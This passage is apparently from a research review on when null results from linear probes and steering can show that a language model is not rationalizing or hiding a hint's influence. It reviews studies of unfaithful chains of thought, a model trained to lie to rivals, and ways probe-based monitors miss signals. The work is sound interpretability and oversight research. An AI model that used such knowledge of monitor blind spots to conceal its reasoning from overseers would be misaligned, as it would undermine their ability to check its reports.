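Even with perfect labels and unlimited data, a linear probe can fail if the label depends on whether two facts match, as in the earlier example with a hint and the model's own leaning. A misreported cause may have the same structure. Suppose the first number in an activation records whether a hint changed the answer, and the second records whether the explanation attributes the answer to the hint. The explanation misreports the hint's role when the two numbers differ, a relation called exclusive-or. The last column gives a linear probe's score for any weights *a* and *b*.

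| Hint changed the answer | Explanation credits the hint | Activation | Misreport? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | (1, 1) | No | *a* + *b* |
| No | No | (−1, −1) | No | −(*a* + *b*) |
| Yes | No | (1, −1) | Yes | *a* − *b* |
| No | Yes | (−1, 1) | Yes | −(*a* − *b*) |

If the four cases are equally common, every linear probe again has an AUC of 0.5. Each class contains two scores of equal size and opposite sign, so whenever one misreport scores higher than one honest explanation, the other misreport scores lower than the other honest explanation. Accuracy can still exceed 50%, because a probe with weights (1, −1) and a cut-off of 1 classifies three of the four cases correctly. But logistic regression would not find those weights, because the two classes have the same average activation.

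A probe that multiplies the two numbers gets every case right, since the product is 1 for honest explanations and −1 for misreports. A researcher can also fit a linear probe only to answers that the hint changed, where the second number alone is enough to identify the misreports.

The linear probe's null result depends on all four cases being common. Models may seldom credit a hint that had no effect, and without that case (the last row), a linear probe with weights (1, −1) gives an AUC of 1.0. Researchers should therefore count the cases before attributing a null result to exclusive-or.

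The model may also have already computed a combination of features that a linear probe could not compute itself. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied a game in which a model should tell an ally a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. The bit is the exclusive-or of the listener's role and the answer the model should give, so a linear probe that read only those two facts could not recover it. Linear probes trained on both kinds of listener still recovered it perfectly. However, the prompt states the bit, and Jayabahu notes that the activations may retain a copy of it.

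Such cases are behind a long debate about what a probe measures. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), Pimentel and colleagues point out that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input. With greedy decoding, for example, a powerful enough probe could always predict from the prompt whether a hint will change the answer. The mere presence of information is therefore a poor test. Usable information is a narrower measure of how much the activations reduce the prediction error of the best probe in a chosen family. In the exclusive-or example, it is zero for linear probes and as large as possible for probes that can multiply their inputs.

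*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) also distinguishes whether information is present from whether it can be decoded linearly. It treats decodability as a matter of degree, since different probes may need different amounts of data. It cites a probe with a nonlinear kernel that recovered syntactic structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. *Excess Separability* credits Belinkov's review with the conclusion that a negative result is weak evidence of absence, because it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable where the researcher looked.

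A more flexible probe does not always help. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) describes a representation that stores only the square of a quantity. It contains information about the quantity's size, but no probe can distinguish 3 from −3. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), small neural networks sometimes did worse than linear probes. For example, when predicting the depth of a nested sequence, the neural networks scored 0.525 and the linear probes scored 0.560.

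### The wrong place or the wrong training data

A probe can miss information at one token that it reads easily at another. Mirtaheri and Belkin used a probe to try to recover the option that a sycophancy hint had suggested to Qwen 3 8B on MMLU questions. At layer 20, the probe's accuracy was 99% at the start of the chain of thought, fell towards the chance level of 25% in the middle, and rose to 95% at the end. A researcher who looked only in the middle would have missed the hint, although it was still in the prompt and later tokens could attend to it. Probes can also fail at some layers. In a version of Jayabahu's game where the model had to infer the secret bit, they stayed at chance through layer 16. Searching more layers and positions exposes this kind of failure, provided the researcher corrects for the extra comparisons.

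Sometimes no single token position is right for a probe. If two classes lie *d* standard deviations apart and their scores follow normal curves, the AUC is Φ(*d*/√2). Suppose the signal occurs at one token in a chain of 200, with *d* = 3. A probe at that token would have an AUC of 0.98. Averaging all 200 tokens divides the signal by 200 but the noise by only about 14, if the noise is independent from token to token, and the AUC falls to 0.56. If every token instead carries a weak signal with *d* = 0.2, a probe at any one token has an AUC of 0.56, while averaging all 200 raises it to 0.98. A researcher who does not know how the signal is distributed should try both single-token and averaged probes, along with an attention probe.

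A probe can also fail because its training examples differ from its test examples. In Jayabahu's game, the correct answer and the answer the model should give are identical when the listener is an ally, so a probe trained only on allies cannot learn to tell the two answers apart. Jayabahu tested such probes on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to lie to rivals, which it did every time. For rivals, the probes' average AUC for the correct answer was 0.006. Probes trained on both kinds of listener scored 1.000 on the same activations. They also had about twice as many training examples, so Jayabahu does not attribute the whole gain to including cases where the two answers differ.

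An AUC of 0.006 is far from a null result, because reversing the scores would give 0.994. But if half the test cases involved rivals and the researcher pooled them with the allies, the scores would be right for one half and reversed for the other, giving an AUC near 0.5. Scoring each group separately would reveal the problem. A probe for rationalization could fail the same way. On ordinary sums, the correct answer and the model's answer usually agree, so a probe trained on those sums might track either one. The two answers differ after the teacher's remark, when the correct answer is 42 and the model's is 52.

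Refitting the probe for each condition can also make a model seem to lose information it still has. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B with 14 variants of a system prompt, without changing the model's weights. Probes refitted on each variant's ally cases and tested on rival cases had AUCs from 0.080 to 1.000. A probe fitted once on a reference prompt and reused across the variants had AUCs from 0.875 to 1.000.

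### Interventions that miss

Steering too weakly can leave every answer unchanged even though the model uses the direction. In an example from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), the model's final activation contains a label *Z*, either 0 or 1. The model gives class zero a score of 0 and class one a score of *Z* − 2, which is −2 or −1, so it always picks class zero. Steering *Z* from 0 to 1 would change no answers, but it would raise the probability of class one from 12% to 27%. Steering *Z* to 3 would change the answer. Researchers should record answer probabilities as well as changed answers, and try several steering strengths. Very strong steering can also hide a real effect, because steering along random directions then changes many answers too.

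The layer where a probe works best may be a poor place to intervene. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens that represent the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the prediction even though probes recovered little about the count. Choosing the layer by probe score would therefore have led to an intervention with no effect. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in language models. Some function vectors, which are directions that make a model carry out a particular task, steered the model successfully even when a two-layer neural network could not decode the relevant output from the activations.

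Tests that remove one direction at a time can miss a cause if the model has backup pathways. Suppose that a hint adds 2 to each of two components, and the model follows the hint whenever their sum exceeds 1. Removing either component leaves a sum of 2, so the answer stays the same. Testing them separately would therefore give two null results, but removing both would change the answer. Later layers can also restore what an intervention removed by attending to the hint in the prompt again. *Refit the Probe* states in its title that single-direction ablation is "not a necessity test". One check, borrowed from amnesic probing, is to train a new probe after the removal. If the new probe can still detect the hint, the intervention left the model another way to use it.

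The intervention may also work as intended on a direction that the model does not use. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed three directions that predicted whether a model would capitulate. Removing the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 changed nothing, while removing one with a score of 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. Even the weakest direction predicted capitulation significantly better than its permutation baseline. The paper infers that a direction needs a higher probe score to affect behaviour than to reach statistical significance. Three directions are too few to locate that threshold, and the other two tests could have missed a real effect smaller than 4.8 points. Still, the results suggest that a failed intervention on a weak probe's direction is little evidence about whether a better direction affects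 the answer.

### Earning a negative conclusion

To support a claim that an effect is absent, a researcher should decide beforehand how large an effect would matter. For a probe, the threshold might be an AUC of 0.55, because a detector that ranks only 55 of 100 pairs correctly has little practical use. Without a threshold, no finite study could support the claim, because it could never rule out a true AUC of 0.501.

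An equivalence test then checks whether the data rule out effects of that size. The researcher calculates a 90% confidence interval for the AUC and concludes that any signal is negligible only if the whole interval lies between 0.45 and 0.55. This amounts to two one-sided tests at the 5% level.

| Test examples per class | Observed AUC | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.41–0.61 | Undecided |
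| 500 | 0.51 | 0.48–0.54 | Negligible |

Both rows would be "not significant" in an ordinary significance test. If the true AUC is exactly 0.5, a study needs about 570 examples per class for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test. Hanley and McNeil argue similarly, without a formal equivalence test, that a small study with a null result may well have missed a real difference, but a null result that persists with an adequate sample is reasonable evidence against a difference of the stated size. Label errors can still invalidate the conclusion. If 15% of the labels are wrong, the upper limit of 0.54 corresponds to a true AUC of about 0.56, which is above the equivalence limit.

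If steering changes none of 100 answers, the true rate of change could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. A researcher should compare this upper limit with the smallest change that would matter, after allowing for any change in the control condition.

A positive control checks that the method can find a signal known to be present. For a probe, a researcher could use the same activations and code to recover which option the prompt hinted at. For interventions, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used small Pythia language models and removed, for each concept, the direction that most directly changes the score of the concept's token. This should harm predictions of that concept more than other predictions.

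| Model and layer | Test detected the control | Control had the wrong effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% |
| Pythia 160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% |
| Pythia 410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% |
| Pythia 410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% |

At layer 8 of the larger model, the control nearly always failed, so a null result there would not be evidence that a direction is unimportant. The paper uses the control only where it had the wrong effect less than 10% of the time, which leaves the two layers of the smaller model. It notes that the same score determines both whether the control worked and whether the test detected it, so the detection rates depend partly on that choice.

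A strong positive control shows that a method works, but not that it could detect a weak effect. Testing that requires a planted signal of known size. A negative result is much stronger evidence if the analysis would have found a planted effect of comparable size. *SeqMaestro* (2026), a genomics tool, creates artificial labels from five real features and checks whether its analysis recovers them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested whether a measure of curvature ever departed from its usual value of 2, and planted signals of known size in a real model rather than a simulation. Before looking at the real directions, it required the method to return more than 3 for a planted direction built to give 4, and about 2 for an ordinary one. The method returned 4.00 and 2.00, so its later readings of 2 were unlikely to come from a faulty measure.

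To find out how strong a signal a linear probe could miss, a researcher could plant one. They would assign random labels to the answers and shift the positive activations by 0.36 standard deviations along a random direction, which gives an AUC of 0.60 along that direction. They would then repeat the whole analysis many times, including the choice of layer, and count how often it finds the signal. In the idealized model with 4,096 dimensions, a probe trained on 500 examples per class would have an average AUC of only 0.51 on this task. It could easily pass the equivalence test above even though a direction with an AUC of 0.60 exists, because the test only bounds the AUC of the fitted probe.

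The analysis should also include a nonlinear probe with its own control. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the linear probe's null result is evidence against a linear encoding, not against the information being present. But flexible probes can also succeed by learning shortcuts. *Steerable but Not Decodable* trained 1,272 neural-network probes and found six cases with high scores on both the real task and a control task, which it counted as nulls. If the linear and nonlinear probes perform alike, the comparison may lack the statistical power to detect a difference. Zhu and colleagues could not distinguish a linear probe from a small neural network on one task even with about 16,000 test examples.

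*Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends repeating probing studies with different random seeds and data splits, and reporting the trend across layers as well as the best score. A null result that holds across seeds and splits is less likely to come from an unlucky fit. An AUC that rises steadily over neighbouring layers without reaching significance is a reason to collect more data.

### What a good linear null rules out

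A null result from a linear test can be informative if the study has enough power. Suppose a researcher thinks a linear signal of a given size is as likely to exist as not. If the study has 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a null result lowers the probability of the signal from 50% to about 10%. With 40% power, it lowers the probability only to 39%.

A well-powered null result is also useful in practice. Linear probes are attractive as monitors because they need only one weighted sum per activation. If a good linear probe cannot detect rationalization at a given layer and token, developers cannot rely on linear probes there, even if a larger network might detect it.

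If rationalization lies along a single direction, a linear probe at the right place should find it, so a null there counts against that claim. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses a linear probe because a nonlinear classifier could succeed by learning boundaries that correspond to no interpretable direction. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) notes that linear readouts and interventions succeed in many settings, and proposes that the transformer architecture explains this. If models usually have linear representations of the features they use, a linear null is stronger evidence of absence than the information-theoretic argument suggests. However, successful probes may be more likely to be published than failed ones, which would make linear readouts look more reliable than they are.

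A null result at many layers is more informative than a null result at one. If one layer computes the exclusive-or of two facts and stores it, a linear probe may be able to read it in later layers. A null result at every later layer would suggest that the model never computed the exclusive-or, or never stored it in a linear form.

But a model might be able to rationalize without computing that result. It could take 52 from the teacher's remark and then write arithmetic that ends in 52, without representing that the arithmetic misstates the reason for its answer. A null result from a probe for the misreport would then be accurate, even though the explanation was still a rationalization.

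## Reported null results and what each one shows

Few published null results include the power calculations and positive controls needed to support a claim that an effect is absent. Their details still often rule out some explanations for the null result, and in several cases one more experiment would help decide among the rest.

### A reasoning model that steering hardly moved

GPT-OSS 20B is an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Cox and colleagues probed and steered it in the same way as their five instruction-tuned models. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 on anachronisms, but on the other three tasks it was considerably lower than for the instruction-tuned models. Steering flipped few answers on any task, hardly more than steering along random directions did.

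Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models mostly work out their answers during the chain of thought, which would explain why the probes were weak. This doesn't fully explain the Anachronisms result, where the probe succeeded but steering still failed. Cox and colleagues speculate that the model has an early answer there but relies more on its written reasoning, perhaps because reinforcement learning puts pressure on that reasoning.

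Only the anachronisms result is a good test of this second idea. If a probe predicts poorly, its direction is probably poor too, so steering along it should have little effect whether or not the model has an early answer. The null steering results on the other three tasks therefore add almost no evidence beyond the weak probe scores.

The probe's weak performance on social behaviour is also hard to explain by the model needing to reason first. The instruction-tuned models judged social behaviour about as well without reasoning as with it, and GPT-OSS 20B can probably do the same. It may form its judgment while reasoning even when it could answer immediately. Cox and colleagues report neither GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy without reasoning nor a removal test, so their results don't show how much it needs the reasoning text.

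The main rival explanation for the null result on anachronisms is that the intervention was poorly chosen. As in the instruction-tuned models, the steering did not change the activation that the probe had read, and it was applied at the layer where the probe scored best. Cox and colleagues also estimated the direction at a single token but added it throughout the chain of thought, where activations may be quite different.

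The steering strength may also have been wrong. Strong steering along random directions flipped up to about half of the answers in the instruction-tuned models but few in GPT-OSS 20B, possibly because the steering vectors were small compared with this model's activations. However, Cox and colleagues leave out the random-direction results at strengths where fewer than half of the responses had a readable answer, which suggests that some steering was strong enough to garble the text. The range of strengths that would change answers without garbling the text may have been so narrow that their sweep missed it.

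This kind of steering can work on reasoning models. Esakkiraja and colleagues flipped up to 79% of tool-call decisions in two of them, using directions estimated before the reasoning began. They steered the prompt as well as the response, and choosing a tool differs from spotting an anachronism, so their result doesn't prove that GPT-OSS 20B should have responded to steering. But it does make reasoning training alone a less convincing explanation for why it didn't.

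A researcher could test whether reasoning normally prevents the steering from changing the answer, or whether the steering itself is ineffective, by making GPT-OSS 20B answer the anachronism questions immediately, with empty reasoning, and steering it along the same direction at the same layer and strengths. If many answers flip, the steering works and the reasoning must normally prevent the change. If few flip, the problem lies in the direction, the layer or the strength. Without this test, the weak probes are moderate evidence that this model settles many answers late, and the failed steering is weak evidence for any conclusion.

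### A hint that seems to vanish and return

Mirtaheri and Belkin found that probes at layer 20 of Qwen 3 8B recovered the hinted option almost perfectly at the start and end of the reasoning but hardly better than chance in the middle. Accuracy followed roughly the same U shape across layers 16 to 24. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model "re-engages" with the hinted option as it approaches its answer.

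Probe accuracy at the end of the reasoning stayed high even when the model's answer did not follow the hint, so the late probes do not simply detect the answer the model is about to give. The activations at that point probably encode the hinted option itself.

The null result shows only that the probes could not detect the hinted option in the sampled vectors. It is less clear that the model had stopped using the hint in the middle, because a model can retrieve the hint from the prompt again without copying it into each new vector.

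The choice of sampling points may explain part of the drop. Before the reasoning, every response is at the same point in a fixed prompt format. Halfway through, one response may be at a comma and another at a chemical formula, and a single probe has to work for both.

A hint can also influence the reasoning without remaining readable at each step. *Thought Branches* (2025) added sentences from unfaithful chains of thought to prompts without the hint. The more of the chain it added, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the rate usually rose gradually instead of jumping at one sentence. Since these prompts contained no hint, its influence must have come through the added sentences. Hinted models also wrote "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests the hint makes them less likely to reconsider.

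If Qwen's responses work similarly, the hint's influence could be growing in the middle of the chain even though a probe for the hinted option detects nothing there. The relevant information would be in which facts the model chooses and in its failure to reconsider, so no vector would need to store the hinted option's letter.

The best test would be to block attention from the middle third of the reasoning to the hint's tokens, then count how many answers still follow the hint. The control would be to block attention to an equally long but irrelevant part of the prompt. If blocking the hint makes the model follow it less often, the model was still using the hint in the middle third and the probe missed this. If nothing changes, the model probably gets the hint's information at the start or the end of the reasoning, and blocking attention from those parts would show which.

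Llama 3.1 8B needs the same test at the end of its reasoning. At that point, the probes recovered the hinted option less accurately than in Qwen or Gemma, though still well above chance. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that Llama may process the hint differently, for example by attending to it directly when choosing its answer.

### No belief tracking in older models

A 2025 forum report tested whether models hold a belief about the final answer and update it as they reason, which is a broader question than commitment. It used five Qwen1.5 models and three-option arithmetic questions, such as adding 10 to 50, multiplying by 100 and dividing by 50.

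The report compared three measurements along each chain of thought. The first was how often the answer stayed the same when the model restarted its reasoning ten times from the end of each sentence. The second was the answer the model gave when its reasoning was cut off. The third was the final answer that linear probes, trained on the middle layer, predicted from each token.

When the original answer was right, nearly all the restarted chains also reached it, from any starting point, except in the smallest model. But answers forced 60–80% of the way through were barely more accurate than those forced at the start, and the probes stayed close to chance until the model calculated the result, when their confidence in the right option rose above 90%. This late rise is a positive control, since it shows that the probes could detect an answer once the model had written it.

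The models' accuracy explains most of this null result. If a model can correctly answer a share *k* of the questions before reasoning and guesses evenly among three options on the rest, its accuracy without reasoning is *k* + (1 − *k*)/3. Solving for *k* gives the last column.

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answers known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6% | 45.8% | 0% |
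| 1.8B | 34.9% | 79.3% | 2% |
| 4B | 42.0% | 88.2% | 13% |
| 7B | 41.7% | 83.3% | 13% |
| 14B | 49.3% | 81.2% | 24% |

Even the largest model knew only about a quarter of the answers before reasoning. A perfect probe for those early answers would be right only about half the time, because it would have to guess the rest. The restarted chains agreed with one another because the models could do the arithmetic reliably, rather than because they had already done it. The null result is believable on these questions, and it suggests that the models used the written steps to reach their answers.

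In the report's brief test on CommonsenseQA, reasoning barely helped, and forced answers matched the final ones more consistently from early on. Yet the probes largely failed even at the end of the reasoning, when the model was about to answer. The model must have had an answer by then or been about to form one, so this is a failed positive control. It shows a problem with the probes, so their failure earlier in the chain is not evidence about beliefs. One possible reason is that the probes had to predict an option letter, and on these questions the chosen option seldom appears in the reasoning as explicitly as the result of a calculation does.

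The report also describes a false positive from the same probing method that produced the misleading null. Probes trained to predict the forced answers instead of the final ones seemed to show two groups of responses that merged partway through the reasoning. The cause was a preference for certain letters that changed from one sentence to the next, and the pattern mostly disappeared once the training data no longer contained that preference.

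Later studies that found early answers differ from this report in several ways:

- Tasks: Cox and colleagues got their best results on questions that models could answer without reasoning.
- Labels: their probes predicted Yes or No, whereas the forum report's probes predicted a letter whose meaning changed with each question.
- Probes: Boppana and colleagues used attention probes, which succeeded on MMLU where linear probes on single tokens failed.
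- Models: the later studies used newer models, and some used much larger ones.

Model size cannot be the main difference, because Cox and colleagues read answers almost perfectly from a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Newer training is not enough to make answers readable early either. On two-step arithmetic puzzles, Kudo and colleagues could not read the final answer from Qwen 2.5 7B before its reasoning, which agrees with the forum report. Most of the apparent conflict therefore comes from differences between tasks, and even a newer model has to work out multi-step arithmetic during its reasoning.

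One test would be to run Cox and colleagues' probes on the old Qwen1.5 14B, using their anachronism questions. A high AUC would mean that the old models also had answers before reasoning, and that the forum report used questions where they did not. A low AUC, if the model answers well without reasoning, would suggest that the models have changed.

### Mentions of a hint that steering cannot increase

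Nguyen and colleagues could predict whether a model mentions a hint, but steering rarely increased such mentions in two of their three models. With the professor hint, steering had almost no effect on Gemma 3 4B on any dataset, or on Qwen 3.5 9B on any dataset except GPQA.

For Gemma 3 4B, this null is fairly precise. Over four kinds of hint on GPQA, its rate of mentions went from 52% to 51%. Each setting had at least 129 test questions, so there were more than 500 responses in total. Even if steering added a mention to 20% of them and removed one from 21%, a 90% interval would exclude a net rise of more than about 4 points, treating the responses as independent.

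The way the vectors were built is unlikely to be the problem, since all four methods gave similar results. In Qwen 3.5 9B, vectors that had no effect on the datasets they were built from still increased mentions on GPQA. A researcher who tested these vectors only on their original datasets would have missed this effect and discarded them.

The choice of steering strength or layer could still explain the null result. Nguyen and colleagues used the same three strengths in all three models, but activations can differ in size between models, so the same strength may be a large change in one and a small change in another. They chose the layer by its probe score on a small, noisy test set. Training scores could not distinguish the layers, because the activations had more dimensions than there were training examples and the probes separated those examples perfectly in every setting.

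A sweep over all layers of Gemma 3 4B would show whether steering failed because it was applied in the wrong place or because the model doesn't use the direction. The sweep should set steering strength as a fraction of the typical activation's length, increase it until the text starts to break down, and then repeat the best setting on new questions. If no setting works, the direction probably correlates with mentions of the hint but doesn't cause them.

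### A null that other training data overturned

Angdembay and colleagues used the human labels in FaithCoT-Bench to probe for unfaithful reasoning, and two of their four tests found no significant signal. The table gives the AUC at the best layer, and the *p*-values account for the selection of that layer.

| Answers | Model | Responses | AUC | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Llama 3.1 8B | 144 | 0.709 | 0.01–0.03 |
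| Wrong | Qwen 2.5 7B | 126 | 0.616 | 0.32 |
| Correct | Llama 3.1 8B | 163 | 0.759 | 0.19 |
| Correct | Qwen 2.5 7B | 200 | 0.701 | 0.014 |

Llama has the highest AUC in the table, but its result is null, which mainly indicates too little data. Only 26 of Llama's correct answers were unfaithful, compared with 48 of Qwen's. The permutation test also processed the activations more conservatively, which lowered Llama's AUC to 0.679 and left Qwen's unchanged.

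The table's significant result for Llama and null result for Qwen don't establish that the models differ in whether they encode unfaithful errors. On wrong answers, their AUCs differ by 0.093, which is only about 1.4 standard errors if the classes are roughly equal in size.

The Qwen null is probably a false negative, because Qwen probes trained on hint-driven answers to logic questions did transfer to these human labels. Angdembay and colleagues therefore treat the signal as "not detected" in the direct test rather than absent. Qwen probes trained on maths questions did not transfer, but their training set contained only 70 hint-driven answers, compared with 185 for Llama. Training set size does not fully explain the results, since Llama's probes transferred from maths but not from logic.

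A researcher could check whether sample size explains Qwen's null result on the direct test by cutting the logic training set to about 100 responses and testing the transfer again. If the transfer disappears, the direct test was probably too small. If it remains, the human labels may be noisier than the hint-based ones, or the errors they cover may be too varied for a probe to learn from directly.

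The steering results aren't decisive either. Steering along the probe's direction flipped 22% of Llama's wrong answers, compared with 8% for a random direction. That is about 11 flips versus 4 out of 51 responses, and the researchers tried only one random direction. They describe the steering experiment as a sanity check.

### Failures caused by the label or the scale

Two tests by Ivanova and colleagues on Qwen3 32B show how a null result can arise from the choice of what a probe should predict. In the first, the probe predicts from a single chain of thought whether it leads to an answer the model rarely gives. The researchers sampled at least 200 responses to each question and kept questions on which the less common answer appeared 10–33% of the time. For each question, they took 15 responses with the common answer and 15 with the rare one, matched for length. Most methods barely beat chance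 on questions from a new domain. Ivanova and colleagues suggest that the difference between the two groups may be very subtle or the methods too weak to detect it.

A third possible explanation is that a linear probe may miss this label because it, too, depends on whether two facts match: an answer is rare if it differs from the one the model usually gives. Text monitors have a similar difficulty, because a single response doesn't show what the others were. GPT-5.2, the monitor, also couldn't use its own judgment to infer Qwen's usual answers to the moral dilemmas, because its own answers did not closely match them.

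A researcher could train one probe on activations from the prompt to predict the model's usual answer, then compare that prediction with the answer in the response. If this works, the information was available and only the single-step probe failed to extract it. If the first probe cannot predict the usual answer on new questions, the activations at that point may not linearly encode what the task requires. Either result would also be relevant to detecting hint-driven answers, because their label depends on what the model would have said without the hint.

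In the second test, probes estimated how undecided the model was partway through its reasoning, measured by the entropy of its forced answers. The researchers scored the probes by *R*², the fraction of variance explained, which is negative when a probe does worse than always predicting the average. On familiar questions, an attention probe reached 0.42, while the linear probe scored below zero. On new datasets, every method had a negative median, and the attention probe fell to −0.88.

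A negative *R*² does not mean that a probe has lost the signal. Suppose that a probe orders every case perfectly but makes each estimate 0.25 too high, and that the true values have a variance of 0.0125. Then

*R*² = 1 − 0.25² / 0.0125 = −4.

A calibration problem is plausible here because average entropy differed greatly between datasets, from about 0.03 on one set of reading-comprehension questions to 0.45 on another collection. Ivanova and colleagues also suspect one. Calculating the rank correlation between predicted and true entropy on each new dataset would settle the question, since a constant error does not affect rank. This explanation is less convincing for the linear probe on familiar questions. The attention probe's success suggests that the signal was spread over tokens that the linear probe did not weight properly.

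### What each pattern of results permits

Probing and steering can each succeed or fail, which gives four patterns. The first three apply only if a result holds on new test data and beats a suitable control. *Steerable but Not Decodable*, the study of function vectors, gives the clearest example of steering without decoding.

| Pattern | Example | Strongest conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable and steerable | Yes-or-No answers in the instruction-tuned models of Cox and colleagues | The direction predicts the answer, and the model responds to it. Whether an early answer or a hint normally acts through that direction needs a mediation test. |
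| Decodable only | GPT-OSS 20B on anachronisms; mentions of a hint in Gemma 3 4B | The activations contain information that predicts the label. The model did not respond to this push at this layer and strength, but it may use the information in another way. |
| Steerable only | Function vectors that change a model's output although probes cannot decode that output | The model responds to the direction. The probe's failure does not make the direction irrelevant, and the steering does not show that the model uses it without intervention. |
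| Neither | GPT-OSS 20B on logical deduction | These methods found no effect at the places tested. With adequate power and working positive controls, the result rules out a linear signal or steering effect above a stated size there, but not rationalization itself. |
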